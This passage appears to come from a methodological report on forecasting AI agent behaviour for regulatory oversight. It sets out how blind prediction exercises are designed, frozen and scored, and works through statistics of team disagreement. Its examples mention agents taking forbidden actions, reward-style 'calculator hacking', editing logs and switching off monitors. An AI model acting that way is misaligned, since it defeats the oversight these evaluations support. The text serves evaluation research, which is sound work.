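Chan deliberately limits information because the proposal is meant to test whether a developer understands its model well enough to predict its behaviour in untested situations. It therefore examines one predictor at a time rather than comparing several, as a blind exercise does.

The developer first submits the results of its own tests, which Chan calls the initial evaluations. A regulator then builds a second set, the test evaluations, for the same kind of task but with more varied inputs. The regulator could also change the tools the model may use or the way the environment responds, or choose different tasks. If the initial evaluations covered help with certain chemical weapons, for example, the test evaluations could cover others. The developer works under supervision so that it can't run the new tests. It reads a detailed description of each one and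 gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model will succeed. If its predictions are hardly better than chance, the regulator can demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release until they improve.

Chan suggests that researchers try limiting what the predictor knows or can do. The regulator could give only an outline of the tests, describe only some of them, or hand over fewer initial results. It could also limit the predictor's time, computing power or use of the model. If the limits are too strict, nobody could predict even a well-understood model, so a poor score would not show that the developer understands its model poorly.

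Yes-or-no answers work badly for rare behaviour. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of the tests, a developer who always answers "no" is right 95% of the time without understanding the agent. Chan's other standard handles this better because it requires the developer to predict more accurately than a comparison group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

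The result can depend on the comparison group. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted molecular biology lab work, some with AI and some with only the internet. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks. The median prediction was 16% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and 40% among virologists. If a developer had predicted 25%, that would have been more accurate than the virologists' median but less accurate than the superforecasters'.

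A simple rule can also be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Their method was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least half, but this selection favours their method because it includes only cases where assuming no change had to be clearly wrong.

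Chan also discusses an incentive problem. Underestimating a dangerous ability can lead to a harmful release, so a regulator may want to penalise it more than overestimating. If each percentage point of underestimation is penalised nine times as heavily as a point of overestimation, the developer does best by reporting a value that it thinks the result has only a 10% chance of exceeding. A developer whose median estimate is 10%, but who sees a one in ten chance of a result above 30%, will report 30%. Chan suggests judging the developer's reasoning as well, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate across many exercises. It would be simpler to penalise underestimates and overestimates equally and have the regulator add its safety margin when it decides about the release.

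### Two objections to prediction evaluations

One of Chan's two doubts about the proposal is that a developer who is unsure how its model will behave could just run more tests. This is a good argument when the new tests closely resemble the real situation, because a measurement is then better evidence than a forecast. But a team can do both by writing down its expectations before running tests it had planned anyway. More tests also don't help if they all share a flaw. OpenAI's simulation was a very large test, and a bigger sample from the same set-up would have underestimated calculator hacking just as badly. The researchers learned how large the error was by comparing a recorded prediction with results from the real product.

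Chan's other doubt is that accuracy may hardly vary between predictors, which would make it pointless to assess each one. The evidence is mixed. Parry and colleagues found large differences between three groups, but the groups were so small that their ranking held in only about three quarters of the resamples. Chen and colleagues found that the leading language models they tested all forecast emerging failures poorly, which supports Chan's doubt, but a more structured forecaster did much better. The doubt matters less in an exercise with several teams, because even if all the teams are equally inaccurate, a client can still learn from the spread of their predictions how much the answer depends on which team they hire.

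### Choosing teams and methods

The American study had at least two teams for each method so that it could tell methods from people, which the Halden study mostly could not, as Liao, in *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance*, explains. A hypothetical example shows what the second team adds:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| One team per method | 2% | 20% |
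| Two teams per method, first possibility | 2%, 3% | 20%, 15% |
| Two teams per method, second possibility | 2%, 15% | 20%, 3% |

With one team per method, method B appears to give predictions ten times as high as method A. The first possibility supports this. In the second, teams using the same method differ about as much as the two methods seemed to. Two teams per method is the bare minimum, because it gives only one comparison within each method. The American study had nine teams for four methods, and three of the teams used the same pair of linked methods.

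For measuring the overall spread, the number of teams can be chosen by how likely one more team's prediction would be to fall outside the range of the others. If n teams come from the same pool and work independently, that chance is 2/(n + 1), which is one in two for three teams, one in three for five and one in five for nine. With three teams, a client's own analyst is as likely to make a prediction outside the published range as inside it.

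If all teams use the same method, the exercise measures how much people differ when they follow the same instructions, while letting teams choose their method measures the disagreement a client would encounter. With a common method, some teams will be using it for the first time, as probably happened with SLIM in the European exercise. At Halden, each team included an expert in its method, sometimes the person who had developed it, so the results show how the methods perform when experts use them. Having every team apply two methods reduces the number of teams to recruit, but each team's second prediction won't be independent of its first.

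The NRC recommended that later studies also control for the analysts' experience. This is difficult in a small field, and Forester and colleagues warn that a method may have too few experienced users to match the teams on experience. If the teams are new to all the methods, the organisers can train them and assign the methods at random. Otherwise, the organisers should at least record each team's experience with its method.

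### Collecting the predictions

Each team should give a probability, a range and its reasons for every question. Yes-or-no answers would hide most of the disagreement between teams. The form should define the range, for example as one the team expects to contain the true rate nine times out of ten. It should not accept a prediction of exactly 0%, because that implies certainty and makes ratios between predictions undefined.

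The reasons are harder to standardise. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* recommends a common language for comparing methods, and the Halden organisers tried to create one with a form on which teams picked and ranked factors from a fixed list. But the methods' own terms often didn't fit the list, and the organisers made little use of the answers. They relied more on an open form where teams gave their reasons in their own words. Reasons are still worth collecting because teams can disagree even when their numbers match. In the American study, some teams using the same method gave similar probabilities for quite different reasons.

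Organisers can also ask forecasters in advance how different results would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the risk of a major outbreak caused by people, and then to say how that estimate would change given various results of a future trial. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Recording these answers makes it harder for a forecaster to dismiss an unwelcome result as irrelevant.

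### Freezing the predictions

The usual tool for freezing a file is a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore commits a team to a particular text, but it doesn't show when the team wrote it.

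Fukushima saved each prediction to a file, recorded its timestamp and hash in the project's own repository, and states openly that these are local records, not an outside registry. Anyone can change a computer's clock and calculate a new hash, so readers have to trust the author about the dates. This is easy for the main prediction, which failed, because nobody would have a motive to backdate a failure, but it would be harder for a successful one. The paper's best results, in which predictions matched the observed type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions, were also not fully registered, because Fukushima fixed the rule for choosing the claims in advance but calculated the reported predictions after the groups had run, using earlier data from single agents.

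| Way of freezing | Can outsiders check the text and date? | Does it prevent hidden alternative versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and timestamp in the team's own files | No, they must trust the team | No |
| Hash published on the day | Yes, once the team releases the file | No |
| Public registry | Yes | Partly, since a team could register more than once |
| Third party that holds the files | Only if they trust the third party | Yes, if it accepts one file per team |

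A team could hash ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. In a public registry, teams that haven't submitted yet can read the entries of those that have. It is probably best for a third party to accept one file from each team and publish all the hashes when the deadline passes. Each file should include a line of random characters, because otherwise a rival could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

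Williams and colleagues registered their predictions on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They registered new predictions on 20 April, after improving their simulation. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The registry proves both registration dates, but no method of freezing predictions can prove that nobody looked at the outcomes early, so readers have to trust the researchers on that.

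Because the earlier versions are on record, readers can also see the effect of each correction the researchers made for mistakes they found after seeing the outcomes. In the April version, their method clearly beat predictions based on OpenAI's older tests, with a p-value of 0.006 (the probability of so large an advantage if the methods were equally good). They then found that they had miscalculated the rival predictions. Correcting this raised the p-value to 0.047, and they no longer treat the comparison as confirmatory. They had also copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their own method.

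### Running the test and revealing the results

The test staff run exactly what the organisers registered, and they finish grading before anyone shows them a prediction. The plan should already cover runs that crash or time out. In the American study, a simulator problem kept one of the four crews from completing a scenario, and one event the teams had predicted produced no data. If the test has to change after the freeze, the teams need a chance to predict again before anyone sees results, and the organisers should keep both versions.

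At Halden, the organisers summarised each team's predictions and had the team check the summary before it saw the crews' results. This check takes little effort and prevents later arguments about what a team meant. After it, the organisers reveal the results to all the teams at once. The NRC also published the teams' comments on how it had compared their predictions with the data, which let the teams object without changing their answers.

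### How blinding fails

Leaks are most likely when the same organisation both makes predictions and helps to run or assess the exercise. At Halden, the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory had staff both in the group that assessed the predictions and on predicting teams, and one member of the HEART team worked for the Halden Reactor Project, which ran the simulator. These overlaps don't show that anyone passed on results, and the assessment group had none to pass on while the teams were working. The protocol therefore protected the exercise better than the separation of people did. In AI, a developer's own team may already know unpublished results for the model. If so, it should declare them or not take part.

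Pilot runs produce results before the official test. The organisers need some pilots to check that the tools work and the agent can finish the task, but they can use a different model or leave the pilots to the test staff. Teams may also run their own pilots. Chan expects this to be most tempting when a regulator is examining a developer, because a poor score could then delay a release.

Both people and language models may already know published results when they make their predictions. Most participants in the American study knew the Halden results and some had taken part in the Halden study, which the NRC lists as a possible reason why their predictions were closer together. If language models make the forecasts, the organisers can follow Vivalt in blocking web search and using only results that appeared after the model's training data ends. The organisers should also keep the information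 pack private until the test is over, because the tested model may otherwise have seen the scenario too.

Contact between teams narrows the spread of their predictions. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their forecasters again, after showing them the trial's result and each other's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together. The study can't separate the effect of the result from that of the other predictions. Teams' predictions can also be dependent without any contact between the teams, for instance if they share a member or ask the same language model, whose forecasts hardly vary between requests.

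To catch such problems, the organisers can have every team declare, before the reveal, which results it has seen, whom it has talked to and which models it has used. If a team was exposed, the organisers should keep its prediction on record, mark it, and calculate the spread both with and without it.

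## Measuring how far the predictions differ

An invented example shows how the organisers can measure the spread. Six teams predict the share of runs in which an agent will take a forbidden action, and answer 0.2%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%.

### Why small probabilities need a logarithmic scale

The average and standard deviation describe the six predictions poorly. The average is 8.0%, and the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a prediction from the average, is 11.3 percentage points. One standard deviation below the average would be −3.3%, which is impossible, and the 30% prediction alone accounts for three quarters of the variance. If the lowest team had predicted 0.002% instead of 0.2%, or one violation in 50,000 runs instead of one in 500, the standard deviation would grow by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

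Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances. The base-10 logarithms of 0.1%, 1% and 10% are −3, −2 and −1, so each tenfold increase adds one. On this scale, the gap between 0.2% and 1% (a factor of five) is larger than the gap between 10% and 30% (a factor of three).

A logarithmic scale is right when someone will multiply the prediction by other numbers. If a client multiplies the violation rate by the number of tasks and the cost of each violation, a rate that is five times too low makes the expected loss five times too low, whether the rate is large or small. Percentage points are better if the client cares about the number of incidents, for instance because staff must review each one. Over a million tasks, the difference between 10% and 30% is 200,000 incidents, while the difference between 0.2% and 1% is only 8,000. A logarithmic scale can also exaggerate disagreements that don't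 matter. Predictions of 0.001% and 0.00001% differ by a factor of 100, but a client who would accept either rate can ignore the difference.

### When to use log-odds

Logarithms of probabilities work badly for measuring spread near 100%. *Aggregating forecasts*, a LessWrong discussion, gives an example in which one person puts the chance of rain at 80% and another at 99%. These probabilities differ by a factor of 1.24, but the corresponding probabilities of a dry day, 20% and 1%, differ by a factor of 20. The measured spread would therefore depend on whether the organisers asked about rain or dry weather, even though the two people's opinions would be the same.

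Odds solve this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the two forecasts are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1. They differ by a factor of about 25 whichever way the question runs. The log-odds of a probability p are:

log(p / (1 − p))

For rare events, 1 − p is almost 1, so log-odds and ordinary logarithms are nearly equal. In the six-team example, the standard deviation is 0.82 with log-odds and 0.77 with logarithms, and most of the difference comes from the 30% prediction. Ordinary logarithms are easier to explain, since most readers find "five times as likely" clearer than "five times the odds". They are adequate if all the predictions are likely to be below about 30%, but log-odds are safer if some teams may expect the behaviour in most runs. The organisers should choose between them before seeing the predictions.

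Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (*Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, 2014) used log-odds to study forecasts by more than 2,300 people on 166 political questions. Their model treats each forecast as the group's shared belief, adjusted for how overconfident or underconfident people with that level of self-rated expertise tend to be, plus a random deviation. They estimated the variance of these deviations for each question and interpreted it as the experts' disagreement on that question. This needs far more data than six teams can supply, but the simpler measures below also use distances from a common centre.

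### Calculating the spread

| Measure | Result for the six teams |
|---|---|
| Highest prediction divided by lowest | 150 |
| The same without the highest and lowest predictions | 10 |
| Median ratio between two teams | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 2.9% |
| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 0.77, or a factor of 5.9 |

The full range, from 0.2% to 30%, is easy to understand but depends entirely on the teams with the lowest and highest predictions. Without those two teams, the range is 1% to 10%. One unusual prediction can't affect this trimmed range much, but the trimmed range leaves out the two predictions that might worry a client most, so the organisers should publish both ranges.

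Both ranges also tend to grow with the number of teams, which makes them hard to compare between exercises. Dropping the highest and lowest predictions leaves four of the six here, but left twelve of fourteen in the Halden study. If the logarithms of the predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.77, the trimmed range is typically a factor of about 10 with six teams and about 70 with fourteen. The six invented teams therefore disagree almost as much as the control-room teams did about the tube rupture, although a factor of 10 looks much smaller than a factor of 100.

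The median ratio most directly helps someone decide whether to ask for a second opinion. Six teams form fifteen pairs. Their predictions differ by a factor of 2 in the two closest pairs, 6 in the median pair, and 150 in the furthest pair.

The geometric mean is a centre from which to measure distances. The six logarithms average −1.537, and raising 10 to that power gives a geometric mean of 2.9%. This is well below the ordinary average of 8.0% because a single high prediction has less influence on the geometric mean.

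The squared differences between each team's logarithm and the average logarithm add up to 2.963. Dividing this sum by five, one less than the number of teams, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.77. Since 10 to the power 0.77 is 5.9, a typical team is within a factor of about 5.9 of the centre, between 0.5% and 17%. Four of the six teams are in that range.

Dividing by six instead would give 0.70, or a factor of 5.0. That version describes the spread among these six teams only, and the identity from the first section requires it. Dividing by five estimates the spread in the larger pool of teams the client might have hired. With so few teams the difference is noticeable, so the organisers should state which divisor they used.

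### How little six teams reveal

A different six teams from the same pool would have produced a different spread. HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a mathematics workbook, gives the standard formula for this uncertainty. If n teams have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the standard deviation in the whole pool runs

from √((n − 1)s² / b) to √((n − 1)s² / a)

where a and b cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For six teams, the workbook's table gives a = 0.83 and b = 12.83. The quantity (n − 1)s² is the sum of squares from before, 2.963, so the interval runs from 0.48 to 1.89. Expressed as factors, typical teams in the pool could be within a factor of 3 of the centre or within a factor of nearly 80.

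With the same observed standard deviation of 0.77 and other numbers of teams, the formula gives these intervals:

| Teams | 95% interval for the standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 to 4.8 | 2.5 to about 70,000 |
| 6 | 0.48 to 1.89 | 3.0 to 77 |
| 10 | 0.53 to 1.41 | 3.4 to 25 |
| 20 | 0.59 to 1.12 | 3.8 to 13 |
| 51 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 4.4 to 9.1 |

With three teams, an organiser can detect that analysts disagree but can put practically no upper limit on how much. Most of the improvement in the estimate comes from the first ten or so teams, and each further team adds little. An organiser who can recruit only five or six should publish every prediction and describe the standard deviation as a rough estimate.

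Small exercises are even less useful for comparing two spreads. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a more detailed information pack makes teams agree more, and gives the old pack to six teams and the new one to six others. If the standard deviation is 0.77 with the old pack, it would have to be below about 0.29 with the new one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. It is a lot to expect a better pack to bring typical teams from within a factor of 5.9 of the centre to within a factor of 2.

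The formula assumes that the teams are independent and that the logarithms are normally distributed in the pool. Six predictions are too few to check whether the distribution is normal. If most analysts roughly agree but a few hold extreme views, the interval is too narrow.

Asking each team about several behaviours takes fewer resources than recruiting more teams. If six teams each predict eight behaviours, the organisers can average the eight variances. This would narrow the interval for a standard deviation of 0.77 to factors between about 4.3 and 9.7, provided that the real spread is the same for every behaviour and that a team's position on one behaviour is unrelated to its position on the others. The Halden results give some support to the second condition, since no method there was consistently high or low. But if one team expects more violations of every kind, its eight predictions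 largely reflect a single opinion, and the interval should be wider.

### Do the teams agree on the order?

A client who can fix only one problem needs to know which behaviour is most likely, and teams can agree on that while giving very different probabilities. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how closely the teams agree on the order of the behaviours, from most to least likely. *Species Associations* (Legendre, 2005) describes the calculation, which adds up the ranks the teams give each behaviour and compares the variation in these totals with the variation there would be if every team gave the same order. W is 1 when the orders are identical and close to 0 when the totals are nearly equal.

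Suppose three teams rank four behaviours from most likely (1) to least likely (4):

| Behaviour | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves money without approval | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Edits a log | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Reads private files | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Switches off a monitor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5. The totals differ from it by −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and the squares of these differences add up to S = 35. With m teams and n behaviours:

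W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) = 0.78

This looks like strong agreement, but W rarely comes out near zero by chance when there are few teams. Legendre gives a formula that links it to r, the average rank correlation between pairs of teams:

W = ((m − 1)r + 1) / m

Unrelated rankings have an average correlation, r, of about zero, so W is about 1/m, which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.33 for three. In the example, r is 0.67. The organisers should report r as well as W, because the value of r for unrelated rankings does not depend on the number of teams.

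To check whether the agreement could be luck, the organisers can compare W with its values when every team's ranking is shuffled at random. With three teams and four behaviours, they can go through every combination of rankings, and W is 0.78 or more in 5.4% of them. The usual chi-squared approximation gives a higher figure, 7.2%. This fits Legendre's simulations, where the approximation detected agreement too rarely when there were few judges. By either figure, three similar rankings of four behaviours are only modest evidence that the teams share a view of which behaviour is most likely.

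W can be moderate when most teams agree and only one differs. In one of Legendre's examples, the "judges" are four species of mite that rank ten sampling sites by how common each species is there. W is 0.44, but three of the species agree fairly well with each other (correlations of 0.56 to 0.84), while the fourth species' ranking is unrelated or opposed to theirs. The organisers should therefore also look at each team's average correlation with the others. A team that stands apart may have misunderstood the question or noticed something the others missed.

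W doesn't measure how far apart the probabilities are. If one team predicted 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% for the four behaviours and another predicted 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 80%, their rankings would match perfectly. At Halden the teams disagreed on both the probabilities and their order. The NRC found that the order of the predicted failure probabilities was not consistent across methods. If a team gives two behaviours the same probability, both receive the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and the formula for W needs a correction for ties.

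### Comparing the spread with the teams' own ranges

Each team has also given a range that it expects to contain the true rate nine times out of ten. Suppose that, in the six-team example, every range runs from a third of the team's prediction to three times it:

| Prediction | Range |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.07% to 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.33% to 3% |
| 2% | 0.67% to 6% |
| 5% | 1.7% to 15% |
| 10% | 3.3% to 30% |
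| 30% | 10% to 90% |

No single rate lies in more than three of these six ranges. For example, a true rate of 4% lies within the ranges of the teams that said 2%, 5% and 10%, but outside the other three. At least three of the ranges must therefore be wrong, whatever the agent does, although each team expected only a one in ten chance of missing the true rate. The organisers can do this check by hand, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

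The variance implied by the teams' stated ranges is only about 14% of the observed variance in their predictions. For a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre. Each team's range extends a factor of 3 either side, or 0.477 on the logarithmic scale, which implies a standard deviation of 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.29 and a variance of 0.084. The observed variance is 0.593. The square root of the difference is 0.71, so the predictions vary by a further factor of about 5 that none of the teams allowed for. To match the observed spread, each range would have had to extend a factor of about 18 in both directions.

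Metrologists, who study measurement, also find that results from different laboratories often vary substantially more than the laboratories' stated uncertainties suggest (Toman and Possolo, 2009, *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons*). They call the excess dark uncertainty. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) reports it even for a fundamental constant of physics, and attributes most of the uncertainty about the strength of gravity to disagreement between experiments, some of which report quite small uncertainties. Software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology therefore allows for an additional component of uncertainty when it combines laboratories' results (NIST, 2020, user manual).

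Comparing the spread of the teams' predictions with their stated ranges can reveal overconfidence but can't rule it out. If the spread is much larger than the ranges imply, some teams were overconfident. If the two match, the ranges may still be too narrow, because an error the teams share would not show up in either.

### Zeros, missing answers and misread questions

Zero has no logarithm, so a single prediction of 0% makes the standard deviation impossible to calculate. A good form doesn't accept zeros, but organisers may have to work with predictions that someone else collected. Satopää and colleagues analysed political forecasts in which each of the 166 questions had received at least one 0% and one 100%. They changed these to 1% and 99%, and mention other researchers who had used 2% and 98% or discarded predictions below 0.1% or above 99.9%. The exact replacement hardly affected their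 own results, as long as it was reasonable.

That reassurance doesn't apply when only a few teams predict rare behaviour. If the lowest of the six teams had answered 0% instead of 0.2%, the typical factor would be 3.9 if the organisers replaced the zero with 1%, 7.3 if they used 0.1%, and 16 if they used 0.01%, so the spread would depend largely on their choice. Using 1% would also rank a team that thought the behaviour impossible above one that predicted 0.2%.

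Ideally, before anyone sees results, the organisers ask the team for the smallest rate that would surprise it. If that isn't possible, they can set a floor at about the lowest rate the test could distinguish from zero, raise every prediction below it to the floor, and also show the result with a second floor. Some measures don't need the exact value. The trimmed range, for example, is still 1% to 10%, because it drops the lowest prediction, which is the zero.

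When a team skips a question, the organisers should calculate the spread from the remaining answers and state how many there were. Filling the gap with the group's average makes the teams appear to agree more than they do. Without the lowest team, the typical factor among the other five is 3.8. Adding their geometric mean as a sixth prediction lowers it to 3.3. Teams may also skip the questions they find hardest, which could make the spread look small where analysts know least. To compare spreads across behaviours, the organisers should repeat the calculation using only the teams that answered every question.

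An extreme prediction may come from a misread question. Suppose the team that said 30% was estimating the chance that the agent takes the forbidden action at least once in ten runs. That corresponds to a rate of 3.5% per run, which is close to the middle of the group. With the corrected figure, the full range falls from a factor of 150 to a factor of 50, and the typical factor falls from 5.9 to 4.0. The misreading would account for more than a fifth of the full range on the logarithmic scale. The NRC traced some outlying estimates at Halden to how analysts had interpreted the information or filled gaps in it.

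If a team has misread the question, its written reasons usually show it. The organisers should ask about the mistake in neutral terms and before the results are known. They should ask every team, because one whose prediction is near the middle may also have misread the question without anyone noticing. If a team confirms the mistake, the organisers can use the corrected figure while keeping the original on record and reporting the spread with each figure.

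Distance from the other teams' predictions is not a good enough reason to remove a prediction. IUPAC, the international chemists' union, has a protocol for studies in which many laboratories test the same method, and it sets the procedure for removing outliers in advance. Removing outliers makes sense when laboratories measure identical samples, because a result far from all the others probably means that something went wrong. But a team with an extreme forecast may be the one that is right. The common rule of discarding anything more than three standard deviations from the average is also useless here, because it can never remove a prediction from a group of fewer than eleven. Among n values, none can be further than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their average, which is 2.04 for six teams.

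## Comparing the predictions with what happened

The teams predicted a rate, which the organisers have to estimate from a count of violations. Twelve violations in 200 runs is 6%, but an agent with a true rate of 5% or 8% could easily have produced the same count. Before calling a prediction wrong, the organisers need to know the range of true rates compatible with the count, which is called the reference interval.

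### Calculating the reference interval

For the loss of feedwater at Halden, the NRC calculated its intervals with Bayes' rule, which starts from an assumption about the rate (the prior) and updates it with the data. It used Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for analysts who want the data to decide as much as possible. This prior has the same effect as having already seen half a failure and half a success. The calculation has three steps:

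1. Add 0.5 to the number of failures and call the result a.
2. Add 0.5 to the number of successes and call the result b.
3. Find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, which any spreadsheet can do.

Given the prior, there is a 90% probability that the true rate lies between these two percentiles.

| Failures | a and b | 90% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
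|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.5 and 10.5 | 0.02% to 17% | about 900 |
| 1 of 10 | 1.5 and 9.5 | 1.8% to 33% | 18 |
| 7 of 10 | 7.5 and 3.5 | 44% to 88% | 2 |
| 0 of 200 | 0.5 and 200.5 | 0.001% to 0.95% | about 1,000 |
| 12 of 200 | 12.5 and 188.5 | 3.7% to 9.2% | 2.5 |

The first and third rows are Halden results. Observing no failures among ten crews is compatible with almost any prediction for an easy event, while observing seven failures among ten crews narrows the true failure rate to within a factor of 2.

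The second row differs from the NRC's report, which gives 1.8% to 16% for one failure in ten. The upper end looks like a mistake. The NRC correctly gives the distribution's mean as 13.6%, but under that distribution the true rate has about a one in three chance of exceeding 16%, and the chance of exceeding the upper end should be one in twenty. The case was only an illustration, so the error affected no team, but anyone who reused the printed interval would wrongly reject predictions between 16% and 33%.

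Many AI researchers use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows with simulated tests that this interval is too narrow when a test has few questions. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. If there are no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the test had proved failure impossible. Bayesian intervals and the Wilson score interval, which standard software can calculate, performed well.

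### Which of the six teams were right?

The six invented teams predicted 0.2%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If the agent breaks the rule in 12 of 200 runs, only the 5% prediction is inside the interval of 3.7% to 9.2%. The 10% prediction is just outside, and the other four are clearly wrong.

If there are no violations in 200 runs, the interval still spans about three orders of magnitude. Only the prediction of 0.2% is inside it, but a prediction of 0.002% would have been too, so we can't use the test to distinguish between them. The prediction of 1% is just outside, but this is only weak evidence against it, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would complete 200 runs without a violation 13% of the time.

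When a test produces no failures, the interval also depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior under which all rates are equally likely. This gives an interval from 0.03% to 1.5%, which includes the 1% team's prediction. The organisers should therefore choose the prior before the test and treat a prediction near the edge of the interval as undecided.

### When 200 runs count for fewer

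Repeating a task many times only shows more precisely how the agent handles that task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty for a test with M tasks and N runs of each:

variance of the observed rate = (variance of the true rates between tasks + average run-to-run variance / N) / M

More runs per task reduce only the second term in the brackets. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the success rate was 48%. Its standard error was 2.5 percentage points if all 400 runs count as independent, but 7.3 points if the calculation accounts for the runs being grouped by task. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 20 tasks would only reduce the standard error from 7.3 to about 7 points.

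The usual standard error is also too small when different questions share material. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one for a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the usual one for a mathematics test that repeats its questions in several languages.

Suppose the 200 runs in the six-team example consist of 20 scenarios with ten runs each, and the 12 violations all come from two scenarios, seven in one and five in the other. The standard error of the violation rate is then 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.7, and the 200 runs give about as much information as 32 independent ones. Scaling the counts down to 32 runs gives a rough reference interval of 1.7% to 16%. The predictions of 2%, 5% and 10% now all fall inside it.

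This shortcut is crude when so few scenarios produce violations. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors corrected for clustering were unreliable in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate worked at every size they tried. They provide code for it. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates clustered standard errors from a table of results.

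The wide interval applies only if the teams predicted the rate across all scenarios of this kind. If they predicted the rate in these 20 scenarios, the differences between scenarios add no uncertainty, because another round of testing would use the same 20. The standard error is then about 1.1 points, even smaller than for 200 independent runs, because in 18 of the scenarios the agent behaved the same way in all ten runs. The same result can therefore refute a prediction about these 20 scenarios but be consistent with a prediction about all scenarios of this kind. The organisers have to state in the question which rate they want predicted.

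Clustering can also change the probability that the agent breaks the rule at least once in ten runs. If the violation rate were 6% in every scenario, that probability would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. But in the example only two of the 20 scenarios had any violations, so the observed figure for a scenario picked at random is 10%. Milletarì and Kundu advise calculating such figures for each task and then averaging them.

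For a fixed number of runs, adding scenarios gives a more precise estimate than repeating them. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Their example assumes larger differences between tasks than they found on GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools. There, differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance, depending on the model and the difficulty level. With those figures, the reduction is still 61% to 67%.

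Run-to-run variation can be large. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between the agents' configurations accounted for only 39% of the variance in scores on three tasks, and the rest was variation between runs of the same configuration. Miller advises against reducing this variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, because that changes the behaviour under test. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to zero raises a model's rate of correct answers from two thirds to three quarters.

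### Separating shared error from spread

The identity from the first section takes only a few lines to derive. Call the outcome y, the prediction of one team x and the average prediction m. The team's error is

x − y = (m − y) + (x − m)

and its square is

(x − y)² = (m − y)² + (x − m)² + 2(m − y)(x − m)

We then average this over all the teams. The first term on the right is the same for every team, so averaging doesn't change it. The last term disappears because the teams' distances from their average add up to zero. This leaves the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance between the teams.

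For the six teams and an observed rate of 6%, the calculation on base-10 logarithms gives

0.593 = 0.099 + 0.494

A typical team was wrong by a factor of 5.9 (10 to the power √0.593), while the geometric mean of the teams' predictions, 2.9%, was wrong by a factor of 2.1. Disagreement between the teams accounts for 83% of the typical squared error on the log scale.

The average of six teams can miss by luck, so the 0.099 is not yet evidence of shared error. The previous section estimated the variance in the whole pool of analysts as 0.593, which equals the typical squared error here but is calculated differently. If the analysts in the pool were right on average, the average of six randomly chosen teams would still have an expected squared error of 0.593 / 6 = 0.099, the same as the observed value. If the agent had broken the rule in 60% of runs, the first term would have been 1.73, which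 luck in choosing the teams could hardly explain.

The uncertainty of the outcome affects only the first term, which would be 0.01 at the lower end of the reference interval for independent runs (3.7%) and 0.25 at the upper end (9.2%). The variance between teams stays at 0.494. With no violations, the organisers can't calculate the identity on a logarithmic scale, but they can still use the reference interval to say that the average prediction was too high by a factor of at least 3 and possibly 3,000.

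Organisers usually need results from several behaviours to tell whether analysts share an error, and they need to record whether each prediction was too high or too low. If the average prediction is too low for seven of eight unrelated behaviours, that suggests a common cause, such as the one that led to low predictions for Halden's hardest events.

### Scoring probabilities

Two other scores work even for a single run or an observed rate of zero. Lower scores are better on both. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the agent broke the rule and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the team gave to what happened.

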